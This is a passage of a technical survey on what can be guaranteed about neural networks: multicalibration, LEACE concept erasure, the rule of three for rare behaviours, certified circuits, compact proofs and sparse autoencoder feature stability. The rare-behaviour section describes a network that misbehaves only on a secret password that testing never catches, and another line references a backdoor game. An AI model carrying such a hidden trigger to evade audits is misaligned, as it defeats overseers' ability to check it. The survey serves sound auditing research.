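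Better algorithms for random examples reduce the search time only partly. When some labels are wrong, finding a parity of k out of n inputs by trying every parity takes time that grows as nᵏ. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) gives the best known time as roughly n^(0.8k) and conjectures that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) proves a bound with a similar exponent. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that works when k grows with n, however slowly.

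These results don't apply when someone can choose the inputs, as anyone with a copy of the network can. A method Goldreich and Levin developed for cryptography can then find parities efficiently, at least when the averages are over uniformly random inputs. It splits the parities into those that include input 1 and those that don't, and runs the network on chosen pairs of inputs to estimate the sum of the squared correlations in each group. It drops any group whose sum is clearly below ε², splits the others by input 2, and so on. Since the squared correlations of all parities add up to at most 1, only about 400 groups can remain at any stage for ε = 0.05. After 100 rounds, the method has found every parity that correlates with the network by more than 0.05.

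Parities are an exception because their structure lets a search discard huge numbers of tests at once. For a general class, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is about as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program receives labelled examples and is told that some function in the class correlates with the labels. It must find a function that also correlates with them, though the correlation may be weaker and the function need not belong to the class. An efficient weak agnostic learner would make step 2 efficient, much as efficient learning was enough for the defender in the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues.

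For some classes, under cryptographic assumptions, the search's running time must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of tests. Suppose a network computes a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without its secret key, even if they can choose the inputs. The class of small Boolean circuits contains a test that matches this function perfectly. An efficient search that found any failing test from inputs and outputs alone would break the function's security.

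*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves a similar equivalence for checking whether a classifier treats every subgroup fairly. It adds that heuristics often solve "hard" learning problems in practice, so they can serve as auditing tools. Anyone can confirm a failing test that a heuristic finds by running it on new samples, but a failing test may still exist when the heuristic finds none.

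Checking whether someone else's model is multicalibrated can be harder than building a multicalibrated model. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies learners that can call a program that finds the best-fitting test in the class for any weighted set of examples. With such a program, a learner can efficiently build a multicalibrated model. But for some classes where this program is very fast, even approximating the multicalibration error of a given model is NP-hard. The learner chooses how to build its model, but an auditor has to check whatever model they receive. A regulator who needed a guarantee might find it easier to build a new model than to check the developer's.

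### A guarantee for every linear probe

There are infinitely many linear probes, but we don't have to check them one by one. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can predict a labelled concept from a network's activations better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every label. To check for grammatical tense, for instance, we would compare the average activation vector for past-tense sentences with the average for present-tense sentences.

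The proof covers any loss function that is convex in the probe's output, including the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. By Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's average loss on one label is at least the loss it would have if every activation with that label were replaced by the label's average activation. If all labels have the same average activation, the probe's output there is the same for every label, so the probe can't do better than the best constant guess. If the averages differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss isn't zero at the best constant guess, so some small change to the probe's weights lowers the loss.

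Information can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose one activation is always 0 for the past tense, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for the present. Both averages are 0, so linear probes fail, but squaring the activation reveals the tense every time.

The restriction to convex losses also matters. Suppose the activation is always 0 for the past tense, but for the present it is 1 with a probability of 90 per cent and −9 otherwise. The averages are again both 0. If the two tenses are equally common, the rule "present if the activation is above 0.5" is still right 95 per cent of the time. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy loss wouldn't find this rule, because cross-entropy is convex and accuracy is not. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still rank one above the other most of the time. In this example,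 a randomly chosen present-tense sentence has a higher activation than a randomly chosen past-tense one 90 per cent of the time.

Belrose and colleagues use their condition to remove a concept from a network. Their method, LEACE, makes the average activations of the concept's classes equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. For 18 part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT, it removed 17 dimensions from a layer's activations. An older method removed 360 dimensions, but linear classifiers could still partly recover the tags afterward.

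Erasing a concept also provides evidence about whether the network uses it, which a successful probe doesn't. When Belrose and colleagues erased the tags at every layer of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, its prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random dimensions had no measurable effect. However, another eraser with the same guarantee raised the loss to 3.16, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to the eraser damaging other useful information. The guarantee is only that no linear information about the concept remains, so an eraser can meet it and still remove other information.

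*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers leakage within subgroups. If women's average activation is higher than men's among nurses but lower among surgeons, the differences can cancel overall while a probe trained on either profession alone still predicts gender. The remedy is to require equal averages within each subgroup, just as multicalibration requires correct predictions within each group.

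Extending the guarantee to all nonlinear probes is probably not feasible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can do this without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. A network could in principle encode a concept cryptographically, so that nobody could efficiently extract it or confirm that it was gone. The guarantee, like probing, covers only concepts that somebody has labelled.

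### Behaviour that never appeared in testing

An analyst worried about one rare behaviour can run the network many times and count how often it occurs. If it never occurs, a standard method from drug-safety research can put an upper limit on how common it could be. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that a drug never causes it. But if none of n patients has had it, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

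If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) for small p. This equals 5 per cent when pn is ln 20, or about 3. So if the behaviour never appears in n runs, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n. For example, if a network never gives dangerous instructions in 10,000 runs, we can say with the same confidence that it does so on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

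The rule doesn't depend on the network's size or how it works, and it needs no search. It is also far more sensitive to rare behaviour than the regularity lemma, since three million clean runs lower the limit to one in a million. But even at that limit, the behaviour could occur a thousand times if people sent the network a billion similar prompts.

Someone also has to recognise the behaviour when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were, and the same question applies to networks. If a checker catches only half the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule gives no limit for behaviours nobody thought to look for, but we can apply it to a long list of behaviours at once if we fix the list in advance. If none of a million listed behaviours occurs in n runs, the limit for each is about 18.4/n at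 99 per cent confidence.

The most important condition is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the limit as applying to the patient population studied. For a network, the corresponding population is the distribution of test prompts. If no prompt is more than 1,000 times as likely in use as in testing, the limit becomes 3,000/n, so a million clean runs only show that the behaviour occurs less than 0.3 per cent of the time in use. If the network misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password, and no test prompt contains it, the tests put no limit on how often the behaviour will occur once someone uses the password.

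The regularity lemma and the condition for linear probes also depend on the distribution of inputs, because both concern averages over that distribution. A model h that passes every test on English prompts may fail the same tests on French prompts, and average activations that are equal for one collection of texts may differ for another.

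## What can be proved about an explanation once it is found?

None of the guarantees for a chosen class of tests requires anyone to understand how the network works. Many researchers instead start with an explanation, such as a circuit, and want to prove that it is right. This is easier than proving that nothing is missing, because they only have to compare the circuit with the network, without also ruling out every other structure the network might contain.

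### Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

A circuit that matches the network on every test image may stop matching it when a few pixels change slightly. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to rule this out. They join the network and a copy of it into one larger network that gives both the same input. In the copy, they fix every component outside the circuit at a constant value, usually zero. The verifier then determines whether any input in a given region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If none does, the circuit agrees with the network to within δ on all the infinitely many inputs in that region.

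Setting components to zero can create combinations of activations that never occur in practice. A different query therefore keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the components outside the circuit take any values the full network could produce on some input in the region. If the circuit's output always stays within δ of the full network's output, the circuit is robust to replaced activations.

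To find a circuit, a program starts with the whole network and goes through its components once, removing each one if the verifier can prove that what remains still agrees with the full network. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement only on sample images. They used four small image networks, one each for recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and one for helping to steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the MNIST network and, in the other three, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image.

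| Network | Components | Average circuit found by sampling | Share of those circuits that passed verification | Average certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling found each circuit in less than a second, but most of those circuits failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits all held throughout it and were only slightly larger. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with ordinary methods were robust to replaced activations, compared with all of the certified circuits of about the same size. For CIFAR-10, however, these certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each to find.

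Each circuit covers only a small region, made up of three images and slight changes to them. For the three classifiers, all three images belong to the same class. On MNIST, no pixel could change by more than 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the certified circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, nearly the whole network.

The results also depend on what counts as agreement. For the three classifiers, the main experiments compared only the score for the correct class and allowed it to differ by 2 points, or 5 for traffic signs. A certified circuit could therefore rank another class first. When Hadad and colleagues required the MNIST circuits to keep the winning digit clearly ahead of the runner-up, 73 per cent of those found by sampling passed.

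The MNIST network has only 10,479 weights. Hadad and colleagues say that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. Finding a circuit also takes many queries, and each query covers both the network and a copy of its circuit.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The whole network is always a faithful circuit of itself, so a useful explanation also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrate them with a network of six nodes. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines its nodes with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

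- v₁ outputs x₂;
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁;
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂;
- v₆ always outputs 0.

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. Removing a node replaces its value with 0. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four combinations of inputs. Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are faithful circuits.

| Kind of minimality | Condition for a faithful circuit | Example | Circuits that qualify | Checks needed for n components |
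|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six nodes | 16 | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 | Up to about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | 5 | n, under an extra condition |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere is smaller | {v₁} | 1 | Up to about 2ⁿ |

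Removing any one of the first five nodes changes the output, so those five form a locally minimal circuit, although Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal. The full set of six is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v₆ doesn't change the output.

For the 31 neurons of the MNIST network, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about five checks. A single pass through all neurons takes 31 checks. Repeating the pass until no more neurons can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit and takes at most 496 checks.

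A locally minimal circuit can still be much larger than necessary. In the six-node network, a single pass removes only v₆, whatever order it follows, because the other superfluous nodes can only be removed in pairs. This leaves five nodes, although v₁ alone would be enough.

This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a condition called monotonicity. The six-node network violates it, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the verifier checks all inputs in the region together with all replaced activations, provided that the replaced activations come from a region at least as large and that any mixture of possible activations is itself possible. Adding a component to the circuit then only restricts that component to its actual value, which the verifier has already checked as one of the possible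 values. Under these conditions, a single pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The mixture requirement is demanding because the activations in a network usually depend on one another.

Finding the smallest possible faithful circuit is NP-hard in general, but monotonicity also helps here. A blocking set is a set of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every blocking set. A program can look for small blocking sets first and use them to calculate a lower limit on the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues did this for 50 MNIST images with blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some cases, the size of the circuit from a single pass matched the limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

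But minimality doesn't lead to a complete list of regularities. In the six-node network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both faithful and subset-minimal. An analyst who found {v₁} would say that the network copies x₂, while one who found {v₂, v₄} would say that it computes x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ and then combines them. Both could prove that their circuit gives the right outputs, and neither would have reason to suspect that the other circuit existed. Requiring the smallest circuit selects {v₁}, but this leaves out four nodes that the network always computes and that happen to cancel.

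Listing all subset-minimal circuits would cover more of the network, but there can be too many of them. If a computation has 30 steps and the network contains two interchangeable components for each, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, subset-minimal circuits.

### Stability when the examples change

A circuit can also depend on which examples the researcher used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a procedure that works with any discovery method. The procedure deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs the discovery method on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if it appears in nearly all the runs.

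The image-classifier experiments used 50 images per class, a deletion probability of 60 per cent and a threshold of 95 per cent. Replacing one image makes no difference in the 60 per cent of runs that delete it. The replacement can affect at most 40 per cent of runs, so a component that appeared in more than 95 per cent must still appear in more than 55 per cent, a majority. The guarantee covers only one replacement because with two, just 36 per cent of runs are certain to stay the same, and the component could lose its majority.

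For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, Anani and colleagues report guarantees that cover up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. Covering that many changes requires deleting each prompt with a probability of 99 per cent, so each run uses only one prompt on average.

The paper says the certified circuit stays the same after such changes, but its proof supports only a weaker claim. For example, a component that falls from 96 to 60 per cent of runs keeps its majority but no longer meets the 95 per cent threshold. If the researcher repeated the procedure on the new examples, that component would drop out of the circuit.

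Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a discovery method that ignored the examples and always returned the same circuit would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues therefore measured accuracy as well. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the certified circuits for one network contained 34 per cent of its channels and classified 95 per cent of images correctly. The best ordinary circuits contained 70 per cent of the channels and classified 83 per cent of images correctly.

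However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. The full network scored 78 per cent, less than either kind of circuit. On a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full network 7 per cent, so the circuits and the network must have disagreed on at least 87 per cent of the images. The circuits may have isolated what the network has learned about each class, but they are not faithful to its behaviour on these images.

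The procedure scales much better than verification. It calculates each image's scores once and reuses them, so it took only about 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for a single run of the discovery method. Anani and colleagues also applied it to GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 candidate connections at the level of detail they used, and they expect it to work on larger models. They warn that people could mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

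### Turning an explanation into a shorter proof

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter, but an explanation should also describe what those parts do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing such descriptions by using them to prove a lower bound b on the network's accuracy, then checking how long the proof is and how close b is to the true accuracy.

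A good explanation of a network makes it possible to prove a bound close to the network's true accuracy with much less computation than running it on every input. Without understanding the network, one can still prove its exact accuracy by running every input, or prove without any calculation that its accuracy is at least 0.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, a component that controls how much information to take from each position. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 17 million possible inputs. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights.

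The brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues shortened it by showing that they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the network is right on all the inputs of this kind that correspond to a given input, it is right on that input too. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proves that the average accuracy is at least 95.3 per cent. Shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. One takes about 2²¹ operations but only proves that the average accuracy is at least 70 per cent.

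The bound falls because each shortcut replaces an exact calculation with a worst case. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total effect is always 0, but someone who considers the parts separately must allow for one adding 0 while the other subtracts 10. An analyst who knows that both effects depend on the same y can combine them first and assume the worst only about what remains. Without a trick like this, the 70 per cent bound drops to 35 per cent.

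The bounds also depend on how closely a network matches the explanation. If attention depended only on the size of each number, a single pattern would describe the table of attention scores. In the trained networks, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, though the ratio varied. Proofs of the same length tended to give better bounds for networks with a higher ratio.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, each of which also has one main pattern. When Gross and colleagues kept only the main pattern of each matrix and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

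For example, if 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01 at random, their total is typically about 0.1, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. If 100 such totals combine in the same way in the next layer, the typical error grows to 1 and the worst case to 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small in practice. If so, even a very good explanation of a deep network might not lead to a useful proof. They suggest that researchers might estimate what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case, as ARC, one of the project's funders, does.

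*Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

In the terms of *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity, and the bound reflects its accuracy. So far, people have had to devise the proofs themselves. Gross and colleagues applied theirs only to one-layer transformers without the usual feedforward layers. Compact proofs also lack a stopping rule like the one in surprise accounting, so a better bound shows that an explanation has improved but not that it is finished.

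### Rival explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs are particularly useful when researchers disagree about how a network works. One such disagreement concerned networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. A network with one hidden layer receives two permutations and must output the result of combining them, so it has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

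*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier explanations. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and picks the permutation that best fits the product. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each neuron instead sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move object 2 to position 4. If the answer lies outside a neuron's set, the neuron raises the scores of permutations outside that set relative to those inside it.

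Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The matrix explanation treats the ReLUs as a black box. The coset explanation is compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

In Wu and colleagues' own explanation, the network uses a small set of vectors that every permutation only rearranges. In their main example, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs, and together these neurons favour the correct answer. This also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned this four-dimensional representation much more often than another with the same number of dimensions. The other needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

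To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues write it as an explanation string π and give it to a program along with the network's weights. For their own explanation, π labels each neuron with its role. The program then works as follows:

1. It uses π to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network's score for the correct answer exceeds every other score.
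3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

The resulting bound is valid even if π is wrong, because a bad π only makes the margin too small or the limit too large. Wu and colleagues' explanation also makes step 2 very fast. The idealised network treats all 14,400 inputs alike, so one run is enough to check it.

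The 100 trained networks had an average true accuracy of 100 per cent. The coset explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 for all of them. The new explanation gave a bound near 100 per cent for about half the networks (at least 95 per cent for 45 of them) and 0 for most of the others. Computing this bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input.

A bound of 0 for a network that is always right means something is missing from either the explanation or the proof. Wu and colleagues examined the networks where their explanation had failed and found two common causes. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every pair of vectors varied between pairs. In others, some of the pairs had no neuron. Of the 100 networks, 45 had one of these problems. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7 per cent, which suggests a few failed for some other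 reason.

The bound is 0 in all of these cases, so it reveals none of this. It would also be 0 if the explanation were right but the proof relied on too many worst cases. Wu and colleagues therefore don't claim to have refuted the coset explanation. They regard it as partly right, and say that some of the worst-case assumptions in their proof may have been stronger than necessary.

Still, the bounds revealed a gap that other tests had missed. Stander and colleagues had intervened on the network's activations, and the results were compatible with their coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results were again compatible with it. All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues still don't understand, also had the neuron properties that the two earlier groups described.

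The method has only been practical where running the network on every input is also practical. In theory, its advantage over this brute-force approach grows with the number of permutations, because its running time increases with the square of that number, while the running time of brute force increases with the cube. But the method also requires an exact mathematical description of the task, which nobody has for most of what a language model does.

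If the bound is 100 per cent, nothing that π leaves out can make the network give a wrong answer, because step 3 already allows for the largest possible effect of what is left out. But the network could still contain a second mechanism that shifts the scores by less than the margin. The proof would then succeed even though the explanation does not mention that mechanism.

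## How much do the tools used in practice find, and do they agree?

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every candidate explanation to see whether more than one fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for a network with 18 connections and found more than 45,000 explanations that met the field's usual criteria.

### Competing explanations of a tiny network

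Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes the XOR of two bits using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They explained it in two ways that researchers also use on larger models.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. In one study, researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading is valid if the neuron's activations separate the gate's two values and each value follows from the gates before it. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 valid readings each, not counting readings that only swap 0 and 1.

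The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. For example, XOR is the same as "a or b, but not both", so one could look for a neuron that computes "a or b". To test a match, researchers swap in activations from other inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different ways.

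Wider networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, not counting the densest circuits. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

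There are so many circuits partly because the criteria are lenient. A circuit qualifies even if it includes unnecessary neurons, so some of the 85 probably contain others. It also qualifies if it works on its own, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every component, including those outside the circuit. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

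A complete list is possible despite these results, because the set of all explanations that meet the criteria is well defined. But for the XOR network, that list would have about 2,500 entries per connection, and many of them contradict one another about what the neurons do. A detector could therefore list every explanation that meets these criteria without showing its user how the network computes XOR.

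### Circuits in language models

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but researchers can compare the circuits that different searches return. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing some of the roughly 32,000 connections between its components. One task was to continue "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". For this task, the program first returned a circuit of 628 connections and, after extra training, one of 390. Their faithfulness scores were 0.997 and 0.995, where 1 means a perfect match with the full model. These scores give almost no reason to prefer either circuit, although the first is about 60 per cent larger.

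Khadka also compared the program's first attempts with circuits that other researchers had published for six behaviours. Together, the attempts contained 42 of the 44 published components. This recall is high, but it covers only components that people had already found, in behaviours they had chosen to study. GPT-2 small also has only 144 attention heads, so a circuit with several hundred connections is likely to include many of them anyway.

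The number of circuits a model appears to use for one task can depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how the model Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. Sun divided the problems into 64 kinds by the lengths of the two numbers, ranked the model's connections by importance for each kind, and compared the rankings. If a rank correlation of 0.4 is enough to call two circuits the same, the model has one circuit for addition. At 0.6 it has about five, and as the threshold approaches 1 the number rises to 64.

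The differences between these groups are real. For example, one group contains problems whose first number is longer and another contains those whose second number is longer, and swapping the lengths can change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But someone would have to choose the threshold before a detector could report how many addition mechanisms the model has.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

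If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary listed the features a model uses, the random numbers at the start of its training shouldn't affect which features it lists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted an entry as shared if it had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Two random directions would almost never meet this threshold, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle.

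For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many meaningful features.

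Larger dictionaries agreed less, which is evidence against the idea that scale will produce a complete list. Agreement also depended on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation. An older type, which penalises the total strength of all entries, gave more consistent results. Earlier studies with that type and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2.

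Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, an entry had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another dictionary. Many entries reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between.

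Removing the entries that reappeared damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable entries. The unstable entries tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries differ individually from one dictionary to the next but together lie in nearly the same subspace, so they are not simply noise. Any two directions that aren't parallel can describe a plane, and if the data don't favour a particular pair, each training run may produce a different one. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to divide up a region of activation space, not about whether the region matters. A list of subspaces would be more reproducible than a list of single directions but less specific about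 what the model represents.

### Are dictionary entries basic units?

Judging whether a list of features is complete also requires defining what counts as one feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They tested completeness by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a smaller one with 768.

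Adding such unmatched entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so they contain information it lacked. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller dictionary has no entry. When the phrase appears, the smaller dictionary's error rises about twice as much as the larger dictionary's.

Larger dictionaries add new features, but they also combine old ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six entries and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one could have nine entries, one for each combination, and use only one. Since autoencoders learn to use as few entries as possible at a time, training favours a "blue square" entry even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

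Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. It broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

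The decomposition shows that the size of a dictionary partly determines which features appear in it. It does not show that the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts. It was also incomplete, since the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the first one's entries. Leask and colleagues found no size at which the dictionary was complete and its entries could not be divided further.

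### When recovery can be proved

Several theorems give conditions for recovering the true features. All of them assume that each activation is a sum of a few of these features.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the features if, among other conditions, each activation contains only a limited number of them, their directions are nearly at right angles, and there are at least as many data points as features. If the number of features is unknown, the theorem identifies the smallest set that fits the data.

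*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the best possible autoencoder is unique and recovers every feature if features are so rare that an activation almost never contains more than one. When several features occur together, some can shrink or vanish in the autoencoder's output.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee two trained autoencoders have nearly the same dictionary and use it in nearly the same way. Both must reconstruct the data with little error, and each must give its active entries the strengths that fit the data best.

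Language models almost certainly don't meet the condition that only one feature is active at a time. A word in an ordinary text has a language, a grammatical role and a topic at once. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries used between 35 and 44 entries per token, and those of Gerasimov and colleagues used 64. The condition that features are nearly at right angles is also doubtful, because the unstable entries are concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace than the stable ones.

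The seed studies check the theorem about agreement more directly. When two dictionaries share only 30 or 42 per cent of their entries, either one of the theorem's conditions fails or the reconstruction errors are too large for the theorem to guarantee much. Nobody can check directly whether a language model meets the conditions on true features, because that would require already knowing the features.

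A theorem about the best possible autoencoder also doesn't guarantee that training will find that autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between autoencoders trained from different random seeds to the many local optima of the training loss, where small changes to the weights don't reduce the loss but a better solution exists elsewhere.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure exactly how well an autoencoder recovers features if they make up the activations. They choose directions to serve as the features, add a few together to create each activation, and train the autoencoder on the results. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), one such benchmark, pairs dictionary entries with these planted features one to one and measures how well their directions align. It also counts how many different features the entries cover, since many entries might track the same one.

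Such tests show that good reconstruction is poor evidence that a method has found every feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and number of active entries. Three popular types explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one setting, but in the other setting every type found only the most frequent features.

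*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an even larger gap between reconstruction and feature recovery. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. The autoencoders reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. To count as a match, a dictionary entry needed a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a planted feature, which puts it within about 18 degrees. The closest entries were typically between 45 and 60 degrees away, and the autoencoders used about ten times as many entries per activation as necessary.

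These experiments covered only a few kinds of artificial data, and real activations may be easier or harder. But they show that an autoencoder can account for nearly all the variance in its data without finding any of the features that produced the data, so the common inference that a good fit means the features were found does not hold.

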